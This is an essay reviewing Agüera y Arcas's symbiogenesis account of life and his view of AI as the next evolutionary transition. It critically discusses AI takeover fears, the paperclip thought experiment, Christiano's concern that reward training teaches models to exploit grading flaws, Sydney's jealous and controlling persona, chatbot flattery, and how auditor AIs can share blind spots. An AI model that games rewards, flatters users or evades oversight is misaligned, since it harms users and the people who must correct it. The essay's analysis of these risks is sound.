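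*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of widespread eukaryotic genes. In the 4,290 groups of genes whose ancestry could be resolved best, Asgard archaea accounted for half of the statistical weight. Genes from the mitochondrion's bacterial relatives mostly serve the mitochondrion. More than a third of the groups had their closest match outside both Asgard archaea and those bacteria, and Tobiasson and colleagues think the cell's ancestors picked these genes up a few at a time from many kinds of bacteria. Agüera y Arcas is therefore right that the branches of the tree of life tangle, but much of the tangling came from small gene transfers rather than the fusion of whole organisms.

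Ancestry alone doesn't reveal the order of events, because the merger could have prompted the host's own genes to change. Chen and colleagues also infer that the mitochondrion arrived late, using branch lengths in gene trees as a measure of time. Tobiasson and colleagues distrust that measure because they found that branch lengths differed more than a hundredfold among genes for energy production that presumably arrived together.

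Dating by molecular clock may have its own flaw. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, points out that mitochondria produce reactive forms of oxygen, which damage DNA. The bacterial partner had evolved alongside oxygen and the host had not, so the merger could have set off a burst of mutation and repair in the host's genes. On a molecular clock, that burst would look like a very long period. Speijer also asks what became of the complex cells that supposedly lived before mitochondria. Biologists have found no surviving lineage of complex cells that never had mitochondria, and the Asgard archaea they have grown in the laboratory have no internal compartments.

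He admits that a large majority of researchers disagree with him. The burst would have to look like several hundred million years of ordinary change, and cells without mitochondria may be missing because later cells with them outcompeted them. Mitochondria seem more likely to have arrived late, though finding an archaeon with a nucleus, which Speijer suggests looking for, would be far better evidence than any molecular clock.

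Researchers may yet find evidence of more mergers. *Functional Specialization of Clathrin‐Independent Endocytic Routes* describes a preliminary study that found larger contributions from several groups of bacteria, and even from viruses. Those findings would fit a history of several symbioses, though the study still places the mitochondrion's arrival at an intermediate or late stage. Even if the mitochondrion came early, much of the cell's new machinery came from duplicated and altered host genes, so the merger might have triggered the change without supplying most of the parts.

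### Bodies that grow from one cell

A major evolutionary transition is a step in which separate replicators become parts of a larger one. Agüera y Arcas counts the emergence of multicellular life as such a step and calls it symbiotic. The biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two types, and *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* applies his division to the standard examples. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, as in the origin of the eukaryotic cell. A fraternal transition joins relatives, as in the origin of multicellular bodies and insect colonies.

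Most multicellular bodies develop from a single cell whose descendants stay together after they divide. Cellular slime moulds instead form a body by gathering separate cells, but *Trait heritability in major transitions* classes the origins of most multicellular lineages as fraternal.

The two types produce novelty in different ways. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, partners of different kinds join mainly because each does something the other can't, while partners of the same kind join mainly for the advantages of size. A bacterium that moves into an archaeon brings thousands of genes with a separate history. A cell that stays attached to its sister has the same genes as its sister, so the differences between muscle, nerve and skin have to evolve later, through changes in the genes of one lineage and in how cells switch them on.

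Agüera y Arcas could correctly reply that a body is still a new, larger replicator made of smaller ones, which is why biologists call the step a major transition. But his explanation of novelty, in which working parts with different histories combine, doesn't apply to this step. The origin of chromosomes is a better example for him to add, because *Evolutionary Connectionism* treats it as a union of unlike genes that were previously inherited separately.

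### Viruses and repeats in the genome

Much of our DNA comes from things that copy themselves. Nearly half of the human genome consists of transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in a genome. Barbara McClintock discovered the first of them in maize in the 1940s. At least 8% of the human genome comes from retroviruses, which insert their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. If a retrovirus infects an egg or a sperm, the offspring can inherit the virus. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins.

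In 2006, researchers at the University of Queensland reported that a retrovirus was becoming hereditary in koalas. It had entered their germ line within about the past century, and it causes leukaemia. Retroviruses that entered animal genomes earlier have supplied useful genes. The placenta depends on such genes, including one for a protein that fuses cells together, which the virus once used to fuse with the cells it infected. Mice without a gene called Arc, which probably also came from a virus, can't form new long-term memories.

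Some elements have also crossed between species. One called BovB makes up a quarter of the cow genome, and a family tree of BovB sequences places cows closer to snakes than to elephants. This is good evidence that DNA can jump between distantly related species. BovB need not have improved cows, though, because an element that arrives once can multiply inside its new host whether or not it does anything useful.

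Agüera y Arcas also cites as evidence the repetition that makes genomes compressible. File compressors exploit repetition, and they shrink the text of his book to about 35% of its original size but a BFF soup after a takeover to 5%. In a random sequence of DNA's four letters, a given string of length L appears with frequency 4^−L, so 3 billion random letters, roughly the length of the human genome, would be unlikely to contain any 40-letter passage twice. When copying happens at every scale, the frequency falls much more slowly with length, as L^−b for some constant b, so long repeats are common. He says classical arguments can't explain such repetition within one genome and concludes that genomes are "aggregates of cooperating replicators".

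The repeats show that a lot of copying took place, but a useless passage compresses just as well as a useful one. In 1980 two pairs of biologists, W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, and Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, argued that some DNA spreads only because it is good at getting copied. In a sexual species, an ordinary gene on one of a parent's two matching chromosomes reaches half of the offspring. An element that also copies itself onto the other chromosome can reach all of them, so while it is rare its share of the population doubles in each generation. If it reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction s, its share grows by a factor of 2(1 − s). This is greater than 1 whenever s is less than one half, so the element can spread even while seriously harming its hosts.

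Michael Lynch's work on small populations explains why so much of this DNA stays. In a population of effective size N, chance outweighs selection when a variant changes fitness by less than about 1/(2N). Suppose an insertion lowers fitness by one part in 100,000. In a population of 10,000, the usual estimate for our ancestors, the threshold is one part in 20,000, so the insertion can spread to the whole population by chance. In a population of 100 million bacteria, selection removes it. Agüera y Arcas notes that bacteria carry little junk DNA and attributes this to the energy it requires. That may well be part of the reason, but population size helps determine whether selection can act on such a small disadvantage. Kay and colleagues likewise suggest that conditions in eukaryotic populations may let duplicate genes accumulate before they are useful.

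Part of the disagreement is about words. Agüera y Arcas writes that in recent evolutionary history, mobile elements and viral DNA have edited our genome more than mutation has. Biologists usually count duplications and insertions as mutations, so to them the claim is that one kind of mutation has changed more DNA than another. He also uses "symbiosis" broadly, as he acknowledges in a note. In that broad sense, even the duplicated genes for RNA polymerase could count as symbionts, which would make the thesis almost impossible to refute.

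Agüera y Arcas does have a point that doesn't depend on definitions. A piece of DNA that has circulated for a long time has already worked somewhere, so inserting it may be more likely to produce something useful than changing a letter at random. Arc and the placental genes fit this idea. But selection on a mobile element favours whatever gets the element copied, which only sometimes helps the host. To show that such insertions matter most, one would have to count how many useful traits came from them and how many from other changes, not measure how much of the genome they fill.

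### Whether parasites become partners

Agüera y Arcas expects most invaders to turn harmless or helpful in time, because a dead host is a dead end for a virus too. Evolutionary biologists once widely believed this. Roy Anderson and Robert May offered a different account in 1982, now called the trade-off theory of virulence. Let α be the extra death rate that an infection causes, m the rate at which infections end in other ways, mainly recovery, and β the rate at which an infected host infects others. Over the whole infection, one host infects on average

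R = β / (m + α)

others. If β were the same for every strain, the mildest would always win. But a virus that multiplies faster often spreads more easily and also does more damage. If β rises with the square root of α, for example, R is highest when α = m. A strain ten times milder than that would infect over 40% fewer hosts, and so would a strain ten times deadlier.

Australia provided a test when it released myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains were milder but still killed 70% to 95%.

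The theory is less of a problem for the viral DNA in our genomes. A retrovirus in the germ line reaches new hosts mainly when its carriers have offspring, so selection against harming them is much stronger. Even so, an old element may be inactive only because mutations have broken it. Agüera y Arcas says that persistence implies an element has become "non-lethal or even friendly", but it implies only that the element is non-lethal.

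The same caution applies to mitochondria. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) points out that although mitochondria and their hosts now can't live without each other, the relationship may not have begun by benefiting both. One partner may have exploited the other until each depended on the other to survive. That would still be a merger, but not the alliance that *What Is Life?* describes.

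### Whether mergers explain the trend

Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms could become more complex over time without anything pushing life in that direction. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so lineages had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. If each lineage starts at that minimum and takes random steps up or down with equal probability, never going below it, the average lineage is about 8 steps above the minimum after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The record for complexity keeps rising, while more lineages remain near the minimum than at any other level. Bacteria are still the most numerous organisms, which fits this picture.

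It also implies that lineages away from the wall should often become simpler, and they do. Chen and colleagues found that within the major groups of eukaryotes, mitochondrial proteins have been lost more often than gained. Among parasites, *Giardia* has only 59 such proteins, while *Trypanosoma* has 1,666. One single-celled species, *Monocercomonoides exilis*, appears to have lost its mitochondria altogether, so even the best-known merger in evolution can be reversed.

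Agüera y Arcas rejects the random walk because he thinks branching and mutation can't add complexity. The duplicated genes in the eukaryotic cell show that they can. Gould's argument is still compatible with the merger thesis, since a merger could be one of the larger upward steps in the walk. Mergers would explain the trend only if they made upward steps outweigh downward ones, perhaps because partners that come to depend on each other can rarely separate again.

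A simulation gives this idea some support. In *Obligate endosymbiosis enables genome expansion during eukaryogenesis*, von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel (2023) modelled hosts and symbionts that have to coordinate when they divide, and found that this need made genomes grow. Over long periods, the pairs that did best had a large host genome and a small symbiont genome, as in real eukaryotes. Because the simulation assumes the merger, it shows how one merger could raise complexity but not how often mergers do so.

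Agüera y Arcas also expects major transitions to become more frequent as there are more complex things to combine. This is hard to test because there have been so few mergers of unlike organisms on the scale of the one that produced the mitochondrion. His list of increases in complexity includes the step from simple animals to animals with nervous systems, but he names no merger behind it. The gene Arc may have come from a virus, but it is only one of the many genes a brain needs.

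## How the theory of life leads to his view of AI

Agüera y Arcas places AI in the history that began with the first replicators. If life is computation, he argues, then intelligence is the kind of computation that living things use to predict their surroundings and one another, and it increases most when many minds combine. People and machines have already combined in this way, so he sees AI as the next major evolutionary transition rather than a rival species. *What Is Life?* contains the first part of this argument, and most of the rest is in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the final chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*.

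### From computing to predicting

Any universal computer can emulate any other, however different their designs. In Antikythera's edition of the first chapter, Agüera y Arcas calls this "platform independence". He credits von Neumann with the insight that function, not mechanism, defines a brain or a computer. If a brain computes, silicon can in principle do the same computation.

Agüera y Arcas notes that the mathematics guarantees the same answer but not the same speed. A very slow copy of a brain couldn't do a brain's job, because an animal gains nothing by working out a predator's path too late. Engineers may well solve that problem, and he expects AIs to run far faster than nervous systems. The bigger assumption is that only a mind's function matters, which no theorem about computers can prove.

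To explain why living things predict, he asks the reader to imagine being an ant. An ant can die by starving, drying out, overheating or being eaten, and it has to move away from each danger before it arrives. It therefore needs a model of what will happen next, around it and inside its body. He pictures the ant walking on a tent. The edges, where the tent touches the ground, are the conditions that would kill the ant. The tent changes shape as the ant burns energy, so the ant can't stay still. With a better model, it can locate the edges more exactly and safely go closer to them.

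This is a plausible account of animals, but prediction isn't the only way to persist. A replicator in BFF has no senses and no model of the soup, and it lasts because it copies itself faster than other code destroys it. Its code depends on having another tape next to it, but if that counted as prediction, so would the fit of a key to a lock. Dynamic stability favours prediction only in things that can sense and act.

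### Whether a good predictor is intelligent

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Agüera y Arcas argues that this one task includes all the others, because a model can attempt anything that people can describe. He thinks even narrow tasks lead to the same general ability. For example, a program that compresses images needs about −log₂ p bits to store data it predicted with probability p. A letter guessed blindly from 26 takes about 4.7 bits, while a letter predicted with 90% confidence takes only about 0.15. A program that compresses pictures of newspapers can therefore save space by learning to read, and he concludes that a powerful enough one would contain a language model.

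On this view, general AI has already arrived. Agüera y Arcas compares the first interactive language models to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Computers improved enormously after ENIAC, but only by degree. He sees no principled place to draw a line for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he rejects a later threshold for superintelligence because he considers humanity already superintelligent as a group.

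Genewein, who is also at Google, frames the matter differently. His essay for Google DeepMind's institute, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), treats the passage from AGI to superintelligence as a subject for research and governance. It discusses four routes: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. Like Agüera y Arcas, Genewein describes general intelligence as a continuum. Systems at the far end of that continuum could still be dangerous, so we can infer little about risk from the lack of a sharp threshold.

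In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection to equating minds with programs. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle accepted that brains carry out programs, and he could have accepted that cells do too. But he denied that running a program is enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm is not enough to get anyone wet.

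The disagreement is over whether a simulation of intelligence is actually intelligent, as a simulated addition is an actual addition, or only a model of intelligence, as a simulated storm is only a model of a storm. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, then Agüera y Arcas is right, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what produced it. If it also means understanding or experience, then performance alone doesn't settle the question.

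The argument also has a gap, because even if every living thing must predict, it doesn't follow that everything that predicts has the kind of mind living things have. The ant predicts to stay alive, whereas a language model predicts because its developers trained it to. Agüera y Arcas concedes in his discussion of economics that AIs have no "obligate drives of their own". He also endorses the philosopher Patricia Churchland's criticism that game-playing AI, unlike real creatures, lacks "competing values and competing opportunities". Language models aren't limited to a game, but they still don't get hungry or tired.

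He is more tentative in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, where he compares the present to the time before Boltzmann, when engineers could build steam engines but nobody had worked out the statistical physics behind them. If the comparison holds, "intelligence is prediction" is better read as a promising hypothesis than as an established definition.

### Many minds in combination

Agüera y Arcas extends the merger thesis from cells to minds. In a 2025 lecture abstract reproduced by Stellar Moments, he attributes "intelligence explosions" among humans and other big-brained species to symbioses like those he sees at life's origin. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) explain the idea more fully in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge build up across generations, and that writing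 and law then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

Agüera y Arcas points out that few modern people know how a flush toilet works. In one experiment he cites, most people couldn't correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they cycled often. He concludes that our achievements are collective, and that language models, which learn from what millions of people have written, are a compressed form of human intelligence.

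Evans and colleagues find a similar pattern inside single AI models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that these steps often read like a debate between different perspectives that question and check each other. By priming and amplifying this debate, they showed that it helped make the models more accurate on hard problems. The debate appeared when the developers rewarded the models only for accuracy, without asking them to debate.

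This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weak evidence that intelligence grows by merger, because all the voices come from one neural network and were never separate. The process looks more like a body growing from a single cell than an archaeon taking in a bacterium. Human cooperation isn't quite a merger either, since people who join a city can usually leave it.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) have since turned the argument into a forecast. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, published in September, they suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This is in some tension with the longer book's claim that AI is already general. They describe an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*), a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools.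 They expect the intelligence of agent networks to lie in the rules and procedures that connect the parts.

### Steam engines and the merged human system

The steam engine is Agüera y Arcas's main example of technology as a partner in a merger. Thomas Newcomen's engine first pumped water out of flooded coal mines, which let miners dig more coal, which could fuel more engines. Agüera y Arcas describes the result as a symbiosis between people and heat engines, and compares its effect on society to that of mitochondria on the cell. In England before the eighteenth century, wages and population moved in opposite directions as plague came and went. Machines eventually allowed both to rise together. Electricity then gave society something like a nervous system, with trains running to common timetables and stocks trading at common prices.

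To show how far the merger has gone, he considers a nuclear weapon detonated in space above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy most electronics on the ground. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, wouldn't notice a comparable event. The United States of 1924 would have coped, because half its households had no electricity and its critical infrastructure was largely mechanical. Today he would expect mass death, because people depend on electronics for water, food and transport.

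The example shows convincingly that people now need machines, and machines plainly need people to build and repair them. Whether this amounts to a major evolutionary transition is harder to say. Agüera y Arcas takes his criteria from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who listed three features of such transitions:

- Entities that could once replicate independently come to replicate only as parts of a whole.
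- The parts divide up the work.
- New ways of storing and passing on information appear.

AI meets the second criterion, and trained models are a reasonable candidate for the third. But AI fails the first, as the steam engine does. People invented both, so neither ever replicated on its own before people adopted it, and people can still have children without either. Agüera y Arcas could reply that a modern city can't reproduce itself without machines. But then the new individual is a city or a whole civilisation, and it's unclear what population of such individuals selection is acting on. His definition of life had the same difficulty with a living Earth.

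He varies in how firmly he calls AI a major transition. He writes that it "may represent yet a further major transition", says a little later that it is one, and in a note expects it to qualify "soon". Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg instead asked whether humans and AI could one day become a new evolutionary individual, in an article that Mullins discusses in *The Next Evolutionary Individual*. Their wording is safer, because a lasting partnership isn't yet an individual.

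Agüera y Arcas and his collaborators are now trying to turn the idea into a research programme. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports on a working group that met on 17 and 18 September 2026. Agüera y Arcas organised it with James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Alice Guan of Google, and Google partly funded it. Biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and a historian of science fiction discussed whether AI is better understood through symbiogenesis than as a master or a tool. They plan a position paper and further projects on combined human and AI systems. Evans called the approach promising, but the report describes no finding that would distinguish symbiogenesis from ordinary reliance on technology.

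### Dominance and the fear of takeover

Agüera y Arcas thinks much of the fear of AI comes from projecting the habits of apes onto machines. He says dominance hierarchies let animals of one species compete for food and mates without constant fighting, but the idea makes little sense between species. For example, the anthropologist James C. Scott argued that wheat domesticated farmers just as they domesticated it, making them work harder and leaving them less healthy and less free. An AI has no use for our food or our partners, and it depends on people and their culture even more than we do. He was scheduled to discuss the same theme in a public conversation on 22 October. According to Long Now's *Baratunde Thurston & Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), he argues that life on Earth does not tend to thrive through dominance and that cooperation is as vital a force as competition.

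He does acknowledge that language models, unlike wheat, learn to imitate human behaviour, including jealousy and the wish to control others. The chatbot persona Sydney displayed both. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI needs to understand such behaviour but should rarely show it.

His second argument, about goals, is that intelligence does not consist of maximising some quantity. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the Earth in factories and kills anyone who interferes. Agüera y Arcas agrees that such an AI would be disastrous, and writes that the fear of extinction "would be justified" if intelligence did work that way.

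His evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who showed in 1969 that people's preferences can run in a circle. In one of Tversky's illustrations, a car buyer plans to get the basic model for $2,089. Each accessory seems cheap next to the price of the car, so the buyer keeps adding them until the total reaches $2,593, and then decides that the basic model was better after all. If every choice increased some measure of value u, we would have

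u(basic) < u(with steering) < … < u(fully equipped) < u(basic)

which is impossible. Agüera y Arcas concludes that people don't consistently maximise anything, and neither do ants, bacteria or companies.

That is a sound objection to treating people as perfect maximisers, but it gives little reassurance about takeover. Humans have inconsistent preferences and have still driven many other species to extinction. An AI could do great harm while pursuing several conflicting goals badly. The danger also does not depend on a desire for status, because control over money, computers or people is useful for almost any goal.

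Agüera y Arcas writes that general intelligence appeared when developers stopped training models on specific tasks and turned to prediction. But training for a score has since returned, and the reasoning models that he and Evans admire learned to debate internally through later training that rewarded correct answers. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that rewards like these could lead to an AI takeover. He worries that training can reward models for scoring well instead of for helping people, so that they learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

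Christiano's reasoning is about how developers train AI, and the history of apes, wheat and mitochondria doesn't address it. At most, that history shows that takeover isn't the usual outcome when different kinds of things come to depend on each other.

### The risks he does grant

Agüera y Arcas ranks the risk from rogue superintelligence above that of a giant asteroid but "nowhere near our known nuclear and climate risks". He says one mad act or one mistake could start a nuclear war tomorrow. He thinks climate change may also threaten human survival, since nobody can yet say how close the planet is to a collapse. He would rather see people dismantle nuclear arsenals, restore the carbon balance and reform the economy than prepare to bomb data centres.

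He takes other harms from AI seriously. It can spread disinformation on a scale that endangers democracy, and it gives governments and employers new means of surveillance. He doubts that any of today's high-status desk jobs will remain beyond AI's abilities, and he suspects that AI may be incompatible with capitalism. He explains why with a thought experiment from the futurist Martin Ford, in which aliens arrive who want only to work, for no pay. Any company that refuses to use them goes out of business. Most people lose their jobs and stop spending, the aliens buy nothing, and the economy collapses. Ford proposes an unconditional income for everyone. Agüera y Arcas is sympathetic to the idea but doesn't claim to know how such an economy would work.

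### When one partner loses

Seeing AI as a partner is less comforting than it may seem, because a merger can go badly for one side. The wheat example offers little reassurance, since Scott argued that farming made most farmers' lives worse for thousands of years. Agüera y Arcas adds that nobody thinks battery chickens are big winners just because there are so many of them. Farmers depend on chickens, which gives them a reason to keep chickens alive but not to treat them well. Mitochondria have survived for perhaps two billion years, but they have lost nearly all their genes and the ability to live alone. In BFF, the first full replicator erased most of what came before it.

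Partners benefit most from helping each other when they reproduce together, as a cell and its mitochondria do. AI models instead spread when companies copy them and customers use them, which favors whatever keeps customers coming back. That can be real help or flattery, and Agüera y Arcas himself complains that chatbots behave like toadies. He also observes that a company can last a long time by selling a harmful product such as cigarettes.

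Figures in his own chapter suggest that humans and machines may no longer increase in number together. Human population growth sped up around 1700 and again around 1945, alongside the transitions to steam and electricity, and machines multiplied too. This time, he expects the number of AIs to explode while the human population peaks and then falls within the century, mainly because richer societies have fewer children.

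He replies that AIs can't do without us. That is true today, because people mine the metals, run the power stations and build the chips. But he also predicts that AIs with robot bodies will soon take on an enormous range of physical work. If he is right, each advance will make AIs less dependent on us, and he relies on that dependence to keep the partnership safe. AI might also continue to need only a few people, and that would not protect the rest.

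### Institutions for AI agents

Evans and colleagues think the partnership needs to be governed. They argue that human feedback on a model's answers resembles a parent correcting a child, and can't scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which AI agents fill defined roles and check one another, as judges, lawyers and juries do in a court. A government's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, for example, while another AI reviews the government's own decisions. People would also keep roles in these institutions. They also warn that fear of a single, all-powerful mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist".

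Checks and balances work only if the checkers fail independently. Suppose each of three auditors misses a fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they share a blind spot or copy one another, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten.

Agüera y Arcas expects societies of agents to be intelligent because their members differ, and warns that intelligence collapses in a monoculture. Many copies of a few commercial models are close to a monoculture, so auditors built from them may well share blind spots. It therefore matters a good deal whether auditors are all copies of the same model, although Evans and colleagues say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role.

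Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that a person or an AI might fill a role equally well, but insists that a named person must be accountable for the system that includes the role. Biology has no model for this, since nobody is responsible for what a cell does. If AI becomes part of a larger human system, people will have to decide who has the authority to change that system or shut it down.
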